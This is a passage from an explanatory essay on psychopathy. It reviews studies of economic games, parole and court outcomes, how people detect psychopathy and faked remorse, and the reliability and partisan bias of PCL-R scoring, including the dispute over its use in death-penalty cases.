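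The result also does not rule out a role for coldness. Each extra point on Factor 2 was associated with an estimated 12% fall in the odds of a fair return. The estimate for Factor 1 was a 5% fall, but its confidence interval ran from an 18% fall to a 10% rise, so the effect could be as large as the one estimated for Factor 2.

In two Greek prisons, coldness was associated with betrayal. Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, had men play a simpler game with fellow inmates. If the first man didn't trust the second, each got €10. If he did, the second man could either split €40 evenly or take €35 and leave €5. Of the 46 men in the second role, 65% chose the even split.

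The prisoners then completed the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. Its primary scale covers selfishness, callousness and manipulation, much like Factor 1, and its secondary scale covers impulsiveness. The 13 men who took the €35 averaged 41 on the primary scale, and the 26 who shared averaged 33 (p = 0.02; the other seven had no score). On the secondary scale the two groups barely differed, at 24 and 22. (One sentence in the paper's discussion credits the secondary scale with the result, but the abstract and the data both point to the primary scale.)

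Ibáñez and colleagues had found something similar among 220 Spanish students, in a game that paid €30 rather than €35 for betraying a partner. Half the students moved first, and only 52 of them trusted their partner, so only 52 trustees had a decision to make. The 19 who took the money scored higher on both Levenson scales than the 33 who shared. When the researchers combined overlapping questionnaires into broader traits, only the trait dominated by primary psychopathy clearly predicted taking the money.

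The prisoners faced the stronger temptation. Betrayal cost the partner €15 in both groups, but it earned a prisoner €15 and a student only €10. If the trustee thinks his partner was certain of an even split, the formula for guilt gives a tipping point of 1 in the prison and 0.67 at the university. Yet the prisoners shared about as often as the students, 65% of the time against 63%. Being a convicted criminal evidently doesn't make someone unwilling to repay trust, at least from another prisoner.

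### Why the studies disagree

Chance could explain much of the disagreement, since the Greek finding rests on 13 men who took the money and the Austrian one on 25 offenders. Larger bodies of evidence are hard to find. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders*, a systematic review, found only 16 relevant studies among 807 search results. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, the pilot study of 35 men, found no relationship between behaviour in several economic games and the total PCL-R score or its two factors. According to the paper, the sample is too small to interpret with confidence.

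Psychopathy questionnaires also differ in what they predict, and the differences aren't consistent across studies. Of the two questionnaires in the Dutch study, only the PPI predicted guilt. Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, also gave their 30 participants two questionnaires, then related the scores to cooperation. According to Balafoutas and colleagues, the Levenson scale predicted uncooperative behaviour among the men, and the PPI did not.

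The wording and timing of the Levenson scale may inflate its link with behaviour in these experiments. One statement that people rate, as quoted in Live Science's *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath*, is "what matters for me is the bottom line". Someone who agrees with this has more or less described how he will play a game for money. The Greek prisoners also filled in the questionnaire after playing, when a man who had just taken €35 from his partner may have been readier to describe himself as selfish. PCL-R raters score Factor 1 from interviews and files, so a weaker link with behaviour in a money game would not be surprising.

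The games differed too. The Greek prisoners and Spanish students made a single decision about a partner, while the Austrian offenders dealt with one investor 20 times and could expect him to send less after a poor return. That gives a cold but calculating trustee a reason to repay that he lacks in a single round. This would explain why coldness predicted betrayal in Greece and Spain but not in Austria. However, the explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the pilot study found no effect of coldness even in games played once. A proper test would have the same people play both versions.

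*Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a meta-analysis, found that people with higher psychopathy scores were, on average, less inclined to cooperate. It also found that the relationship between psychopathic traits and earnings depended on the kind of game.

### When the partner can retaliate

Two other games test whether the fear of losing money can replace guilt as a motive for sharing. In the dictator game, one player receives some money, say €10, and decides how much to give to another, who must accept it. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, in which case both get nothing. An offer of €1, which is safe in the dictator game, is risky in the ultimatum game because many people would give up €1 to punish someone who is trying to keep €9.

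Rosenberger and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which psychopathic offenders kept most of the money in the dictator game but, in the ultimatum game, made offers as fair as those of non-psychopathic participants. So the possibility of retaliation led them to make fair offers, presumably without making them feel more guilty. They also rejected unfair offers at least as often as comparison groups did, so they seem to know what a fair share is and to resent getting less. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* raises the possibility that this readiness to punish encourages cooperation.

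*Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* did not find the same difference between the games. People scoring high on primary psychopathy made lower offers to strangers in both. But the money and the punishment were imaginary, so participants lost nothing if an offer was rejected and had little reason to make a better one. The paper mentions the hypothetical scenario as a possible explanation, but also notes that its sample was larger than earlier ones, so the earlier results may have been partly due to chance.

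The meta-analysis examined how far people take account of a partner's ability to retaliate. It found no difference associated with psychopathy, so high scorers apparently adjust to the threat about as much as other people do. A fair offer in the ultimatum game is therefore poor evidence of anyone's character, since someone with no concern for the other player would often make the same one.

### Dealing with the same person again

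Most betrayals outside the laboratory later harm the betrayer, for example through the loss of a customer or friend. *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders* points out that even people with strong antisocial tendencies form alliances, for instance to run criminal enterprises. Researchers study such cooperation with repeated games, most often the prisoner's dilemma.

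In the version that Balafoutas and colleagues used, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 9 and the other gets 1. Defecting therefore earns a player more in a single round, whatever the other does.

Now suppose they play ten rounds, and one of them cooperates at first and then copies whatever his partner did last. A partner who always cooperates earns 70. One who always defects earns 9 in the first round and 3 in each of the other nine, for a total of 36. A selfish player therefore has good reason to cooperate until the last round, when he can defect without consequences and finish with 72. But if the other player cooperates no matter what, always defecting earns 90. Repeated play can replace guilt only if the partner responds to betrayal, and it stops working when a player knows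 the game is about to end.

Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008), in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, had criminal psychopaths from high-security psychiatric hospitals play a repeated game against a computer. The patients defected much more than healthy adults from the general population, and earned more by doing so. The computerised opponent can't have punished defection enough to make it a bad strategy. The patients may have noticed this, in which case their defection reflects the opponent's play as much as their own character. The study also can't separate the effects of psychopathy from those of custody, because only the patients were confined.

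Rilling and colleagues scanned participants' brains while they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with human partners outside the scanner. Participants who scored higher on psychopathy, particularly men, defected more often and were less likely to keep mutual cooperation going. Ending mutual cooperation is a worse sign than defecting against a stranger, because both players were already benefiting from it. But *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that one of the earliest studies of this kind found that men high in psychopathic traits were no more likely to defect than men low in them.

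The theorist Linda Mealey offered one explanation for persistent defection. According to *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, she suggested that people with primary psychopathy may follow a fixed antisocial strategy, which can fail over time as others learn to avoid them. In *Is it good to be bad?*, Ene, Wong and Salali (2022) review the related idea that evolution has kept psychopathy rare because cheats prosper only while most people cooperate. They doubt that such a fixed strategy exists, since psychopathic traits vary by degree and people generally adapt to their circumstances.

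*The strategy of psychopathy* (2013) supports the view that people with milder psychopathic traits are selective. Undergraduates talked in small groups for ten minutes and then, without warning, played a prisoner's dilemma once with the people they had just met. The researchers designed the game so that defectors would face no punishment or damage to their reputation. Students who scored high for callousness and manipulation were more likely to defect against someone who had interrupted them often, and against someone with whom they had found no sign that they would meet again, such as a shared acquaintance or academic subject.

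These students apparently thought it was worth cooperating with someone they might see again, even though they had no reason to within the game. However, the researchers did not assign interruptions or shared acquaintances at random, so the conversations with more common ground may just have been friendlier. The two interaction effects also come from one group of students and need replication before anyone relies on them.

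Partners could not easily have protected themselves by watching for warning signs. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* used the same conversations and asked observers to guess who had gone on to defect. The observers guessed inaccurately and didn't agree with one another.

### Sanctions without guilt

The games suggest that someone who feels little guilt may still keep an agreement if his partner can retaliate or withdraw. His partner doesn't need to know what he feels but must notice a betrayal, and he must care about what he would lose afterward.

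Players in these experiments can usually tell when they are being treated unfairly. The responder in an ultimatum game sees the offer before deciding whether to accept it, and the investor in a repeated trust game sees how much comes back each round. Most people who cheat for a living try to keep their victims from noticing. If Daniel told a pensioner that her savings were growing, she had no reason to stop sending him money, so the threat of her stopping could not have kept him honest. The games are therefore much better evidence of what sanctions can do when cheating is visible than when someone must first uncover a lie.

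Future losses also matter only to people who think about them. Daniel, whose score comes mostly from Factor 1, might treat a profitable customer well for years. The same incentive is less likely to work on Mark, who scores high for impulsivity and lack of long-term goals, even though he probably feels more guilt than Daniel. The Austrian results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because the offenders with high Factor 2 scores were erratic in both directions and lost no money as a result.

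The sums were small in all of these studies. The Austrian offenders earned about €7 each from the whole game, and the Dutch participants could win a bonus of up to €10. Even the €35 in Greece, which may have mattered more to men buying goods from a prison account, is tiny compared with a pensioner's savings. Small stakes could make people with high psychopathy scores look better than they are, since sharing a few euros is a cheap way to make a good impression. The Greek researchers often sensed that volunteers doubted the study was independent of the prison authorities.

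Small stakes could also hide the effect of guilt in people who do feel it. A student who keeps €5 too much has done little harm and may feel little guilt. The difference between her and someone who feels no guilt might be much larger if the other player stood to lose a home. Experimenters can't ethically arrange that, so they can't learn from these games how either person would behave with so much at stake.

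## Parole boards and the men they released

A parole board takes a much bigger risk than an investor in a trust game. It may release a man who then attacks somebody, or keep a man in prison for months or years when he could safely have been released. But the board also knows more than an anonymous investor, because it has the man's file and can usually have someone question him.

### What a board sees and what it must predict

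Under a 1991 act, the parole system in England and Wales had to consider mainly the risk that a prisoner would commit another offence during the time he would otherwise have spent in prison (Hood and Shute, *Parole Decision-Making*, 2000). In *Paroling lifers*, Michael Crowley, who conducted parole hearings in Canada, also calls assessing risk the most important task of any board. He thinks predicting what people will do is difficult even in the best circumstances.

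Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, followed 1,035 Pennsylvania parole cases in 1977 and 1978. Prison staff first recommended release or refusal. A board analyst then summarised the file in a page or two and added a recommendation. Next, a board member interviewed the prisoner about his conduct in prison, attitudes, feelings and plans. The other members usually just signed the folder. In a pilot study of 250 cases, the final decision matched the interviewer's recommendation 98% of the time.

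This gave one conversation a lot of potential influence, especially as interviewers spent only five to ten minutes reading a typical file. How credible a prisoner seemed in the interview helped predict the interviewer's rating of his risk, and little in the file predicted who would seem credible. Still, the interviewers agreed with the analyst in at least 90% of cases, and good discipline in prison was the factor most strongly associated with release, so a charming man who kept getting into fights would have been at a disadvantage.

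### What "2.5 times more likely" means

The best-known evidence that psychopathy helps people to get parole comes from Canada. In *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) reviewed the files of 310 male federal prisoners and classed 90 as psychopathic from their PCL-R scores. These 90 had committed more violent and non-violent offences than the others, yet they were about 2.5 times more likely to get conditional release. Spears (2010), in *Early release too easy for psychopaths*, puts the figure at 2.43 for sexual offenders and 2.79 for other offenders. The psychopathic men also tended to return to prison sooner, after one year rather than two, according to *Get out of jail early in Canada*, a report in Maclean's.

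The figure of 2.5 could be a ratio of probabilities or a ratio of odds. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 non-psychopathic prisoners get released. Their probability of release is 30%, and their odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying the probability by 2.5 gives psychopathic prisoners a 75% chance of release. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 gives about 1.07, which corresponds to a chance of only 52%. The gap between the two readings grows as release becomes more common:

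| Other prisoners' chance of release | Psychopathic prisoners' chance if 2.5 is a ratio of probabilities | Their chance if 2.5 is a ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 22% |
| 30% | 75% | 52% |
| 50% | impossible (125%) | 71% |
| 80% | impossible (200%) | 91% |

The study's abstract doesn't give the two groups' release rates or specify whether the ratio compares odds or probabilities. An odds ratio seems more likely, because researchers usually use logistic regression for outcomes with only two values, such as release or refusal, and logistic regression produces odds ratios. The figure could be a ratio of probabilities only if no more than 40% of the other men were released.

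Release rates vary widely between systems. Pennsylvania's board granted parole in 85% of the cases it decided. *Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions About Parole Suitability* (Guy, Kusaj and colleagues, 2014) reports that 11% of 5,181 life prisoners in California got parole. With an odds ratio of 2.5, psychopaths would be released at a rate of 93% against 85% for other prisoners in Pennsylvania, and 24% against 11% in California. Spears's report that prisons grant early release to psychopaths "two-and-a-half times more often" is therefore probably an exaggeration, although the difference could still be large.

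### Whether charm explains it

Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson predicted that psychopathic sexual offenders would often win release by "putting on a good show" at the hearing. When the release figures matched this prediction, they concluded that psychopathic men are very good at persuading parole boards. This is a reasonable guess, since the defining traits of psychopathy include superficial charm and lying.

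The researchers worked from files and did not observe the hearings, so they could tell which men were released but not whether a man was released because he cried convincingly. Testing that would require recording the hearings and asking people who don't know the men's PCL-R scores to rate how sincere each man seems. For this explanation to hold, high scorers would have to seem more sincere, and boards would have to release the men who seemed more sincere more often than other men with similar records and prison conduct.

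High scorers could also get out more often without charming anyone, for example by applying more often. Suppose that every application has a 30% chance of success, whoever makes it. A man who is willing to apply twice then has a 51% chance of release, compared with 30% for a man who applies once. That is an odds ratio of about 2.4, close to the Canadian figure, although the board treats the two men identically. The official summary of the study refers to success in "applications for conditional release", which might mean that the researchers took the number of applications into account. In their abstract, the researchers also made their prediction about success in applications, but they reported the result only as being granted release.

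Failing quickly can have a similar effect. The researchers coded each man's complete history of conditional release. A man who returns to prison after one year can be released again sooner than a man who lasts two years, so he may accumulate more releases. A revoked conditional release even adds points to a PCL-R score, as it did to Mark's, and only a man who has been released can have a release revoked. If the study counted releases from before the rating, the men's high scores were partly a result of being released.

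The type of sentence matters too, because conditional release in Canada isn't always a parole board's choice. Most prisoners with fixed sentences who haven't been paroled earlier are released under supervision on a date set by law, which is called statutory release. In figures published by PSEPC, Canada's public safety department at the time, 132 men from one prison's clinic for sexual offenders had received conditional release by 1995. Of these, 94 left on their statutory release date, 23 on day parole and 15 on full parole.

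Prisoners serving life don't get statutory release. A man who has killed his wife and has no earlier convictions may have a low PCL-R score and a life sentence, while a man like Mark has a higher score and a series of fixed sentences. If the Canadian study counted statutory releases, which parole boards don't decide, this difference in sentences could make psychopathic men look more successful with the boards.

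Porter suggested to Spears that psychopaths are probably putting on a good show for everyone, not just the parole board, because boards also receive reports from therapists and case managers. Some evidence suggests that such reports matter. Forde (2014), in *Risk assessment in parole decisions*, studied 100 life prisoners in England and Wales and found that parole decisions were related to the recommendations of psychologists and probation officers. Those recommendations were in turn related to the more subjective parts of the risk assessments. A manipulative prisoner would therefore have reason to impress the staff who assess him as well as the board. But a prisoner can also get a good report by behaving well, and a study of files would have trouble distinguishing that from manipulation.

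### Age and practice

*Investigation of the criminal and conditional release profiles of Canadian federal offenders* (Porter, Birt and Boer, 2001) examined the criminal careers of 317 men, 93 of whom had scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The high scorers failed on release significantly faster than the low scorers throughout adulthood. Low scorers did better on release as they got older, while high scorers did worse. If psychopathic offenders get by on manipulation, one might instead expect them to improve with practice.

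The researchers also compared the men's charges with their convictions. If a man was learning to talk his way out of trouble, fewer of his charges should have ended in conviction as he aged. The high scorers showed no such trend, and the researchers concluded that these men may not have been getting better at manipulating the legal system. This counts against the idea that psychopaths become steadily better actors, but it is only indirect evidence about parole, since prosecutors and judges have different information from parole boards. The sample was very similar in size and composition to the 310 men in the 2009 study, so the two studies may share many of the same prisoners, and their shared finding that high scorers fail sooner may not be a replication.

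### Finnish courts and Canadian judges

Researchers examined the cases of 546 people convicted of homicide in Finland between 1995 and 2004. Offenders with more psychopathic traits were more likely to have left the scene and to deny responsibility. They were also more likely to receive a reduced sentence and to appeal successfully to a higher court. These results concerned the researchers because of psychopathic offenders' potential to manipulate the justice system.

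The findings fit the idea that manipulation works, but there are other explanations. A defendant who denies a killing has more to dispute on appeal than one who has confessed, so he may win more often even without manipulating anyone. Finnish law also allows a lighter sentence for someone with diminished responsibility. If a court thought that a severe personality disorder diminished a man's responsibility, the judges could have shortened his sentence because they recognised his psychopathic traits, rather than because he fooled them.

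In some Canadian cases, judges hear about the offender's PCL-R score. Lloyd, Clark and Forth (2010) examined 136 hearings on whether to detain dangerous offenders indefinitely and found a trend for PCL-R scores to be related to the outcome. Judges in such hearings have an expert's testimony about the defendant's personality as well as their own impression of him.

### Massachusetts and California

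A better test of the charm explanation would separate the two factors of the PCL-R. Charm, lying and manipulation belong to Factor 1, so if these traits help men impress boards, men with high Factor 1 scores should get out more often. Daniel should be more likely to get parole than Mark, although their total scores are the same.

Krstic, Harris and Knight (2021), in *Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, compared psychopathy scores with parole board decisions for 207 men from a Massachusetts treatment centre for sexually dangerous offenders. Factor 1 scores were unrelated to the board's decisions. Men with higher Factor 2 scores were more likely to be selected for gradual release, which the researchers had not expected. The factors also interacted, so that men with pronounced Factor 1 traits were less likely to be released if their Factor 2 scores were also high.

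This last result is especially hard to reconcile with the charm explanation, because a man usually needs high scores on both factors to reach 30. In Massachusetts, the men whose Factor 1 traits hurt their chances seem to have been those who most resembled the classic criminal psychopath.

It's harder to see why a board would favour impulsive men with antisocial histories. Perhaps it was more cautious about men who had abused children, who were over-represented in the sample. If those men tended to have low Factor 2 scores, high scores would appear to improve a man's chance of release. This is speculation, and the whole pattern comes from one unusual institution. It's also not clear that the board made a mistake by releasing men with high Factor 2 scores, since psychopathy did not predict reoffending in this sample. The Static-99, a short checklist based largely on criminal history, did predict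 sexual reoffending.

The California study is much larger, and its results also fit poorly with the Canadian ones. Psychologists assessed the 5,181 life prisoners with the PCL-R and two broader risk tools, the HCR-20 and the LS/CMI, and then gave each prisoner an overall risk rating. Prisoners rated low risk were far more likely to get parole. PCL-R scores had little further influence on decisions once the other two tools were taken into account. But they were associated with the overall rating, so a high score would generally have gone with a worse rating and a lower chance of release. This is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for psychopathic prisoners. However, California's board had a psychologist's risk assessment for every prisoner, and charm may work better on people who lack that information.

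### Files against hearings

Parole boards could be poor judges of sincerity even if psychopathic prisoners have no special talent for deceiving them. In *Decision Making by Parole Interviewers*, Ruback and Hopper (1986) tested whether meeting a prisoner helps interviewers predict his success on parole. In 1982, four interviewers estimated each of 103 prisoners' chances of completing parole successfully, before and after the interview. The interviews changed their estimates. Their impression of a prisoner's honesty depended partly on how much information he volunteered, how polite he was and how much he fidgeted.

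The researchers checked the records 32 months after the interviews. Among the 47 prisoners released on parole, the interviewers had predicted failures less accurately after meeting the prisoners than before. A manipulative prisoner could exploit this sort of error, because politeness and sitting still are easy to fake.

The study could only measure parole outcomes for men who were released, though. If an interviewer correctly sensed that a man was dangerous and the board kept him in prison, that success would be missing from the results. If the board released a man who then failed on parole, that mistake would be included. With only 47 men, a few cases could also change the results considerably.

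Carroll and colleagues followed a larger sample of 838 released prisoners for a year, with equally discouraging results. The interviewers' predictions were virtually unrelated to what the men were known to have done. A statistical formula based on case information did better. The interviewers had seen the files too, so the hearing alone can't explain their poor predictions. They may have misread the files or given too much weight to the wrong facts.

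For most of the 1990s, England and Wales separated the parole interview from the decision. A board member visited each prisoner serving a fixed sentence and wrote a report, but never sat on the panel that decided the case. The panel could therefore learn what the prisoner had said without observing his manner, though the interviewer's impression of him could still affect the report.

### How firmly the claim is established

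The claim that psychopaths charm parole boards goes well beyond the evidence. One Canadian group found that prisoners who scored high on psychopathy got conditional release more often, but nobody has shown that the prisoners' behaviour at hearings was the reason. The studies from Massachusetts and California found little sign of a similar advantage. They covered different prisoners under different rules, so they don't refute the Canadian result, but they make it unsafe to assume that it holds for parole in general.

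The right policy for boards depends on why psychopathic prisoners get out more often. Porter wants parole and prison staff trained in psychopathy and in spotting faked emotion, which would help only if staff are being fooled and can learn not to be. If men like Mark get out more often because they have fixed sentences, training won't change that. Giving less weight to how a prisoner comes across is a safer recommendation, because it doesn't depend on whether psychopaths are good actors. Ruback and Hopper's interviewers, who met an ordinary mix of prisoners, made worse predictions after the meetings than before.

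## How well people and tests recognise psychopathy

Ruback and Hopper's interviewers were trying to predict how prisoners would do on parole, not to identify psychopaths. A parole board that could recognise psychopathy would at least know when to be wary of a prisoner who comes across well in an interview. Untrained people can recognise psychopathy slightly better than chance, even from a few seconds of video.

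### First impressions

In 2009, the psychologists Katherine Fowler, Scott Lilienfeld and Christopher Patrick showed 40 students short clips from PCL-R interviews with men in a federal prison in Florida. Each clip lasted 5, 10 or 20 seconds and had video, sound or both. The researchers left out any talk of crime, so the men mostly discussed family, friends, work or school. The students read brief descriptions of psychopathy and its two factors, then rated how well each man fitted them on a scale from 1 to 7.

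*An Examination of the Communication Styles Associated with Psychopathy* (ten Brinke, Porter and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the students' ratings of 88 of these men. The average rating correlated at 0.23 with the total PCL-R score, 0.35 with Factor 1 and 0.26 with Factor 2. If the scores and ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that 61% of the men above the median on Factor 1 would also be above the median on the students' ratings, compared with 50% if the students were guessing.

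Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger usually has only their own impression, which would be less accurate than the average of 40 ratings because averaging cancels out many individual errors. Judging by how closely the students agreed with each other, a typical student's ratings would correlate at about 0.2 with Factor 1 and a little over 0.1 with the total score.

The students also knew they were looking for psychopathy and had just read a description of it. They were trying to match a PCL-R score that a rater had based partly on the same interview, so they may have been sharing the rater's impression of a man rather than detecting how he treats people.

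The students were more accurate with the 5- and 10-second clips than with longer ones. Each clip showed a different man, so the men in the longer clips may have been harder to judge. Another possible explanation is that people sense something wrong at first and are then charmed by the psychopath, though 20 seconds is not long for that to happen. Ten Brinke and her co-authors call the finding provisional.

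The researchers also examined which cues the students were responding to. Men with higher Factor 1 scores gestured more, used more angry words and were more likely to give a smile that reached the eyes. The students took all of these as signs of psychopathy. They also counted speech without "um" and "uh", which wasn't a sign of it in this sample. These cues would make a poor checklist, since only 8 of the 50 men whose faces the researchers could code gave a smile that reached the eyes.

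In *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018) found that judges could detect primary psychopathy in brief social interactions only when they heard the complete audio. Judges who were more trusting in general were less accurate about people with high scores. This may do them little harm in daily life, where few people score high.

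### Faking fear and remorse

Cleckley thought psychopaths understand other people's emotions well enough to imitate them. *The Mask of Sanity Revisited* (Book, Methot and colleagues, 2015) tested this by showing men a photograph of a frightened face and asking them to copy it. Coders checked each man's expression for typical features of fear, such as wide eyes and raised eyebrows, and students rated how genuine it looked.

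Among 31 prisoners, those with higher Factor 1 scores tended to copy the face more accurately (r = 0.27) and look more genuine (r = 0.22), but neither correlation was statistically significant. Using the Levenson scale's measure of primary psychopathy, the researchers found significant correlations of 0.31 to 0.38 in 40 students and in a combined group of prisoners and other men. The photograph stayed in view throughout, so the men could copy the expression without knowing when a frightened person would make it.

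A second study tested faked remorse, which is of more interest to a parole board. In it, 45 male students described something they had done and did not regret, while pretending to be sorry. The researchers offered them lottery tickets for a convincing performance, and other students rated how genuine the remorse seemed. Total psychopathy scores were unrelated to these ratings (r = −0.01). Factor 1 scores correlated weakly and not significantly with the ratings (r = 0.14), but the correlation rose to 0.42 when the researchers controlled for Factor 2.

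The 0.42 is weak evidence that lacking guilt helps people fake it. The researchers used a short form of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, and what they call Factor 1 is that questionnaire's fearless dominance factor, which measures confidence rather than a lack of guilt.

The numbers are also inconsistent. Controlling for Factor 2 could raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.42 only if the two factors correlated at about 0.67 among these students, although they are usually unrelated on this questionnaire. With a correlation of 0.67, the adjusted correlation for Factor 2 should have been about −0.45, but the paper reports −0.32. At least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

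In the third study, 70 students watched four violent offenders fake remorse, one for each combination of high and low scores on the two PCL-R factors. The students rated the two men with high Factor 1 scores as more sincere than the other two, by 1.6 to 2.9 points on a seven-point scale. With 70 raters, the differences between these four men are well established, but only two of them had high Factor 1 scores. If Factor 1 made no difference, those two would still be rated the two most sincere about one time in six.

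None of these studies included anyone expressing real remorse, so they can't show whether observers would mistake a good fake for the real thing.

Someone faking an emotion also has to hide what they do feel. In *Would I lie to you?*, Porter, ten Brinke and colleagues (2011) studied "leakage", the brief appearance on the face of an emotion that someone doesn't mean to show. They showed 100 students happy, sad, frightening, disgusting and neutral pictures. For each picture, the students showed what they felt, faked an emotion or kept a straight face. Coders then checked 365,550 frames of video for unintended emotions.

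Students who scored higher for interpersonal manipulation, a Factor 1 trait, leaked for less time when they were faking (r = −0.27), while those who scored higher for an erratic lifestyle leaked for longer (r = 0.22). The total psychopathy score was not related to how long students leaked.

The researchers had expected people with shallow emotions to have less emotion to reveal by accident. However, the manipulative students also showed fewer stray emotions when expressing what they really felt, and this correlation was stronger (−0.35). They may just have had better control of their faces. The researchers reported no such link for callous affect, the trait closest to shallow emotion.

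Students with high psychopathy scores fooled observers no more often than other students did. Observers did no better than chance at judging whether displays of sadness, fear and disgust were sincere, and only slightly better than chance with happiness, so the students had little to gain from being better actors.

The evidence suggests that Factor 1 traits help a little with faking. Most of the correlations are about 0.2 to 0.4, so these traits account for about 4% to 16% of the differences in performance. Impulsiveness may make people worse at faking. Daniel would probably fake remorse more convincingly than Mark, but nobody has shown that the difference is large enough to change a parole board's decision.

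### Agreement between trained raters

A trained PCL-R rater works from a long interview and a file. If two raters score the same person very differently, at least one of them must be wrong. Researchers use the intraclass correlation to measure agreement between raters. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and close to 0 when one rater's scores don't help predict the other's.

Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*, a guide for practitioners, gives reliability values of 0.86 to 0.94 for total PCL-R scores in research. Research teams train their raters to a common standard, check their work, and retrain or replace those who disagree too much, which courts and hospitals usually don't do.

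Agreement in real cases can be much worse. In a Belgian study, different raters scored the same men in prison and in hospital, and the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.42. Some of that disagreement may come from differences between the two institutions' records. But agreement is sometimes higher. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of Mexican prisoners, cites other values from real cases that range from 0.45 to 0.92.

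In Texas, differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in total PCL-R scores among 558 sexual offenders, even after researchers allowed for the offenders' self-reported antisocial traits. The differences were smaller among the 11 evaluators who had attended a PCL-R workshop than among all 14, which suggests that training reduces them.

Palo Alto University also describes a study in which licensed clinicians' scores varied more than those of trained graduate students but predicted later violence better. The clinicians had interviewed the offenders, while the students had only read the files. Interviews may have given the clinicians useful information along with more opportunities to be misled.

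### Scoring for one side

The evaluators in Texas were helping courts decide whether to detain sexual offenders indefinitely after their sentences ended, which is called civil commitment. When both sides in a trial hired experts, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores averaging around 24, while the defence's gave the same men around 18. Agreement between the opposing experts was only 0.39.

The experts may have scored in favour of the side paying them, or the lawyers may have chosen experts who already tended to score high or low. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues assigned experts to sides so that lawyers could not choose them.

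Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score offenders' files for what they thought was a real legal case. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the training lasted two days, and that each expert then met a supposed lawyer for the prosecution or the defence. The lawyer made slightly slanted remarks, such as that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and hinted at more paid work in future. The experts read real records and an invented interview transcript, and were paid $400 each.

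In fact, all 108 experts were scoring the same offenders, and only four guessed that the case was a sham. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that in the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. That gap is wide enough to put Daniel, who scores 25, on either side of the usual European cut-off. The effect was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the rater's judgement.

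The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairings, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, though normal error should have produced a gap that large in fewer than 3%. Partisanship explains only part of this. Assuming the gaps follow a bell curve, about 13% of pairings would still have differed that much in the same direction if the two sides had given equal scores on average. Hiding from experts which side hired them would reduce the problem, but much ordinary disagreement would remain.

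The experts saw only written records of the offenders, so the offenders' charm could not have affected these results. Every expert worked for either the prosecution or the defence, so the experiment can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored offenders too high, the defence's scored them too low, or both.

More experienced experts were no less prone to this bias. When the researchers later sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to it, the participants tended to name people unlike themselves. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

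### The dispute over death sentences

In some American death penalty cases, the jury hears evidence about whether the defendant will be dangerous. Pacific Standard describes the case of Thomas Barefoot, convicted of murdering a police officer in Texas in 1978. Two psychiatrists told the jury that he would remain a threat to society. The jury recommended death, and the state executed him in 1984. Hare had not yet published the PCL-R, but experts have since used it to support such predictions.

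A defendant who escapes execution will normally stay in prison, so the relevant risk is that he will commit serious violence there. David DeMatteo and 11 other experts reviewed the research on this risk in *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (2020). They concluded that the PCL-R can't predict with reasonable precision that an individual will be seriously violent in prison, and that experts should not use it for this purpose in capital sentencing.

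Mark Olver and a larger group of researchers replied in *Reliability and validity of the psychopathy checklist-revised in the assessment of risk* (2020), pointing out that the statement covered violence in institutions generally, not just capital cases. They also questioned its data and presented new analyses. DeMatteo's group stood by its conclusion in *Death Is Different* (2020). Hare, Olver and colleagues then challenged that conclusion again in *The PCL–R and capital sentencing*.

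Part of the disagreement is about how accurate a test must be before a court may use it. Prisoners with high scores could be more violent as a group even if most of them never seriously hurt anyone in prison. The PCL-R would then help a prison decide whom to watch more closely, but a high score would be a poor reason to execute a particular man. The case against using the test is strongest where a mistake is irreversible, especially since opposing experts can give the same person very different scores.

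Despite the dispute, lawyers and experts still routinely introduce the checklist in risk assessments, civil commitment cases and parole decisions, according to Palo Alto University. The guide advises experts to report a range rather than a single number and to give the two factors separately. Some researchers would go further and leave out Factor 1 unless there is a compelling reason to include it. They argue that it is less reliable than Factor 2 and predicts reoffending less well, yet has more influence on how dangerous a person seems. Experts who left it out would say less in court about the feelings that psychopaths supposedly lack.

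### Employees and prisoners

Even a test that raters always scored consistently could mislead an employer, because psychopathy is much rarer among job applicants than among prisoners. An imaginary test might flag 80% of people who have the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 90% of those who don't (its specificity). These figures do not describe the PCL-R or any other real test.

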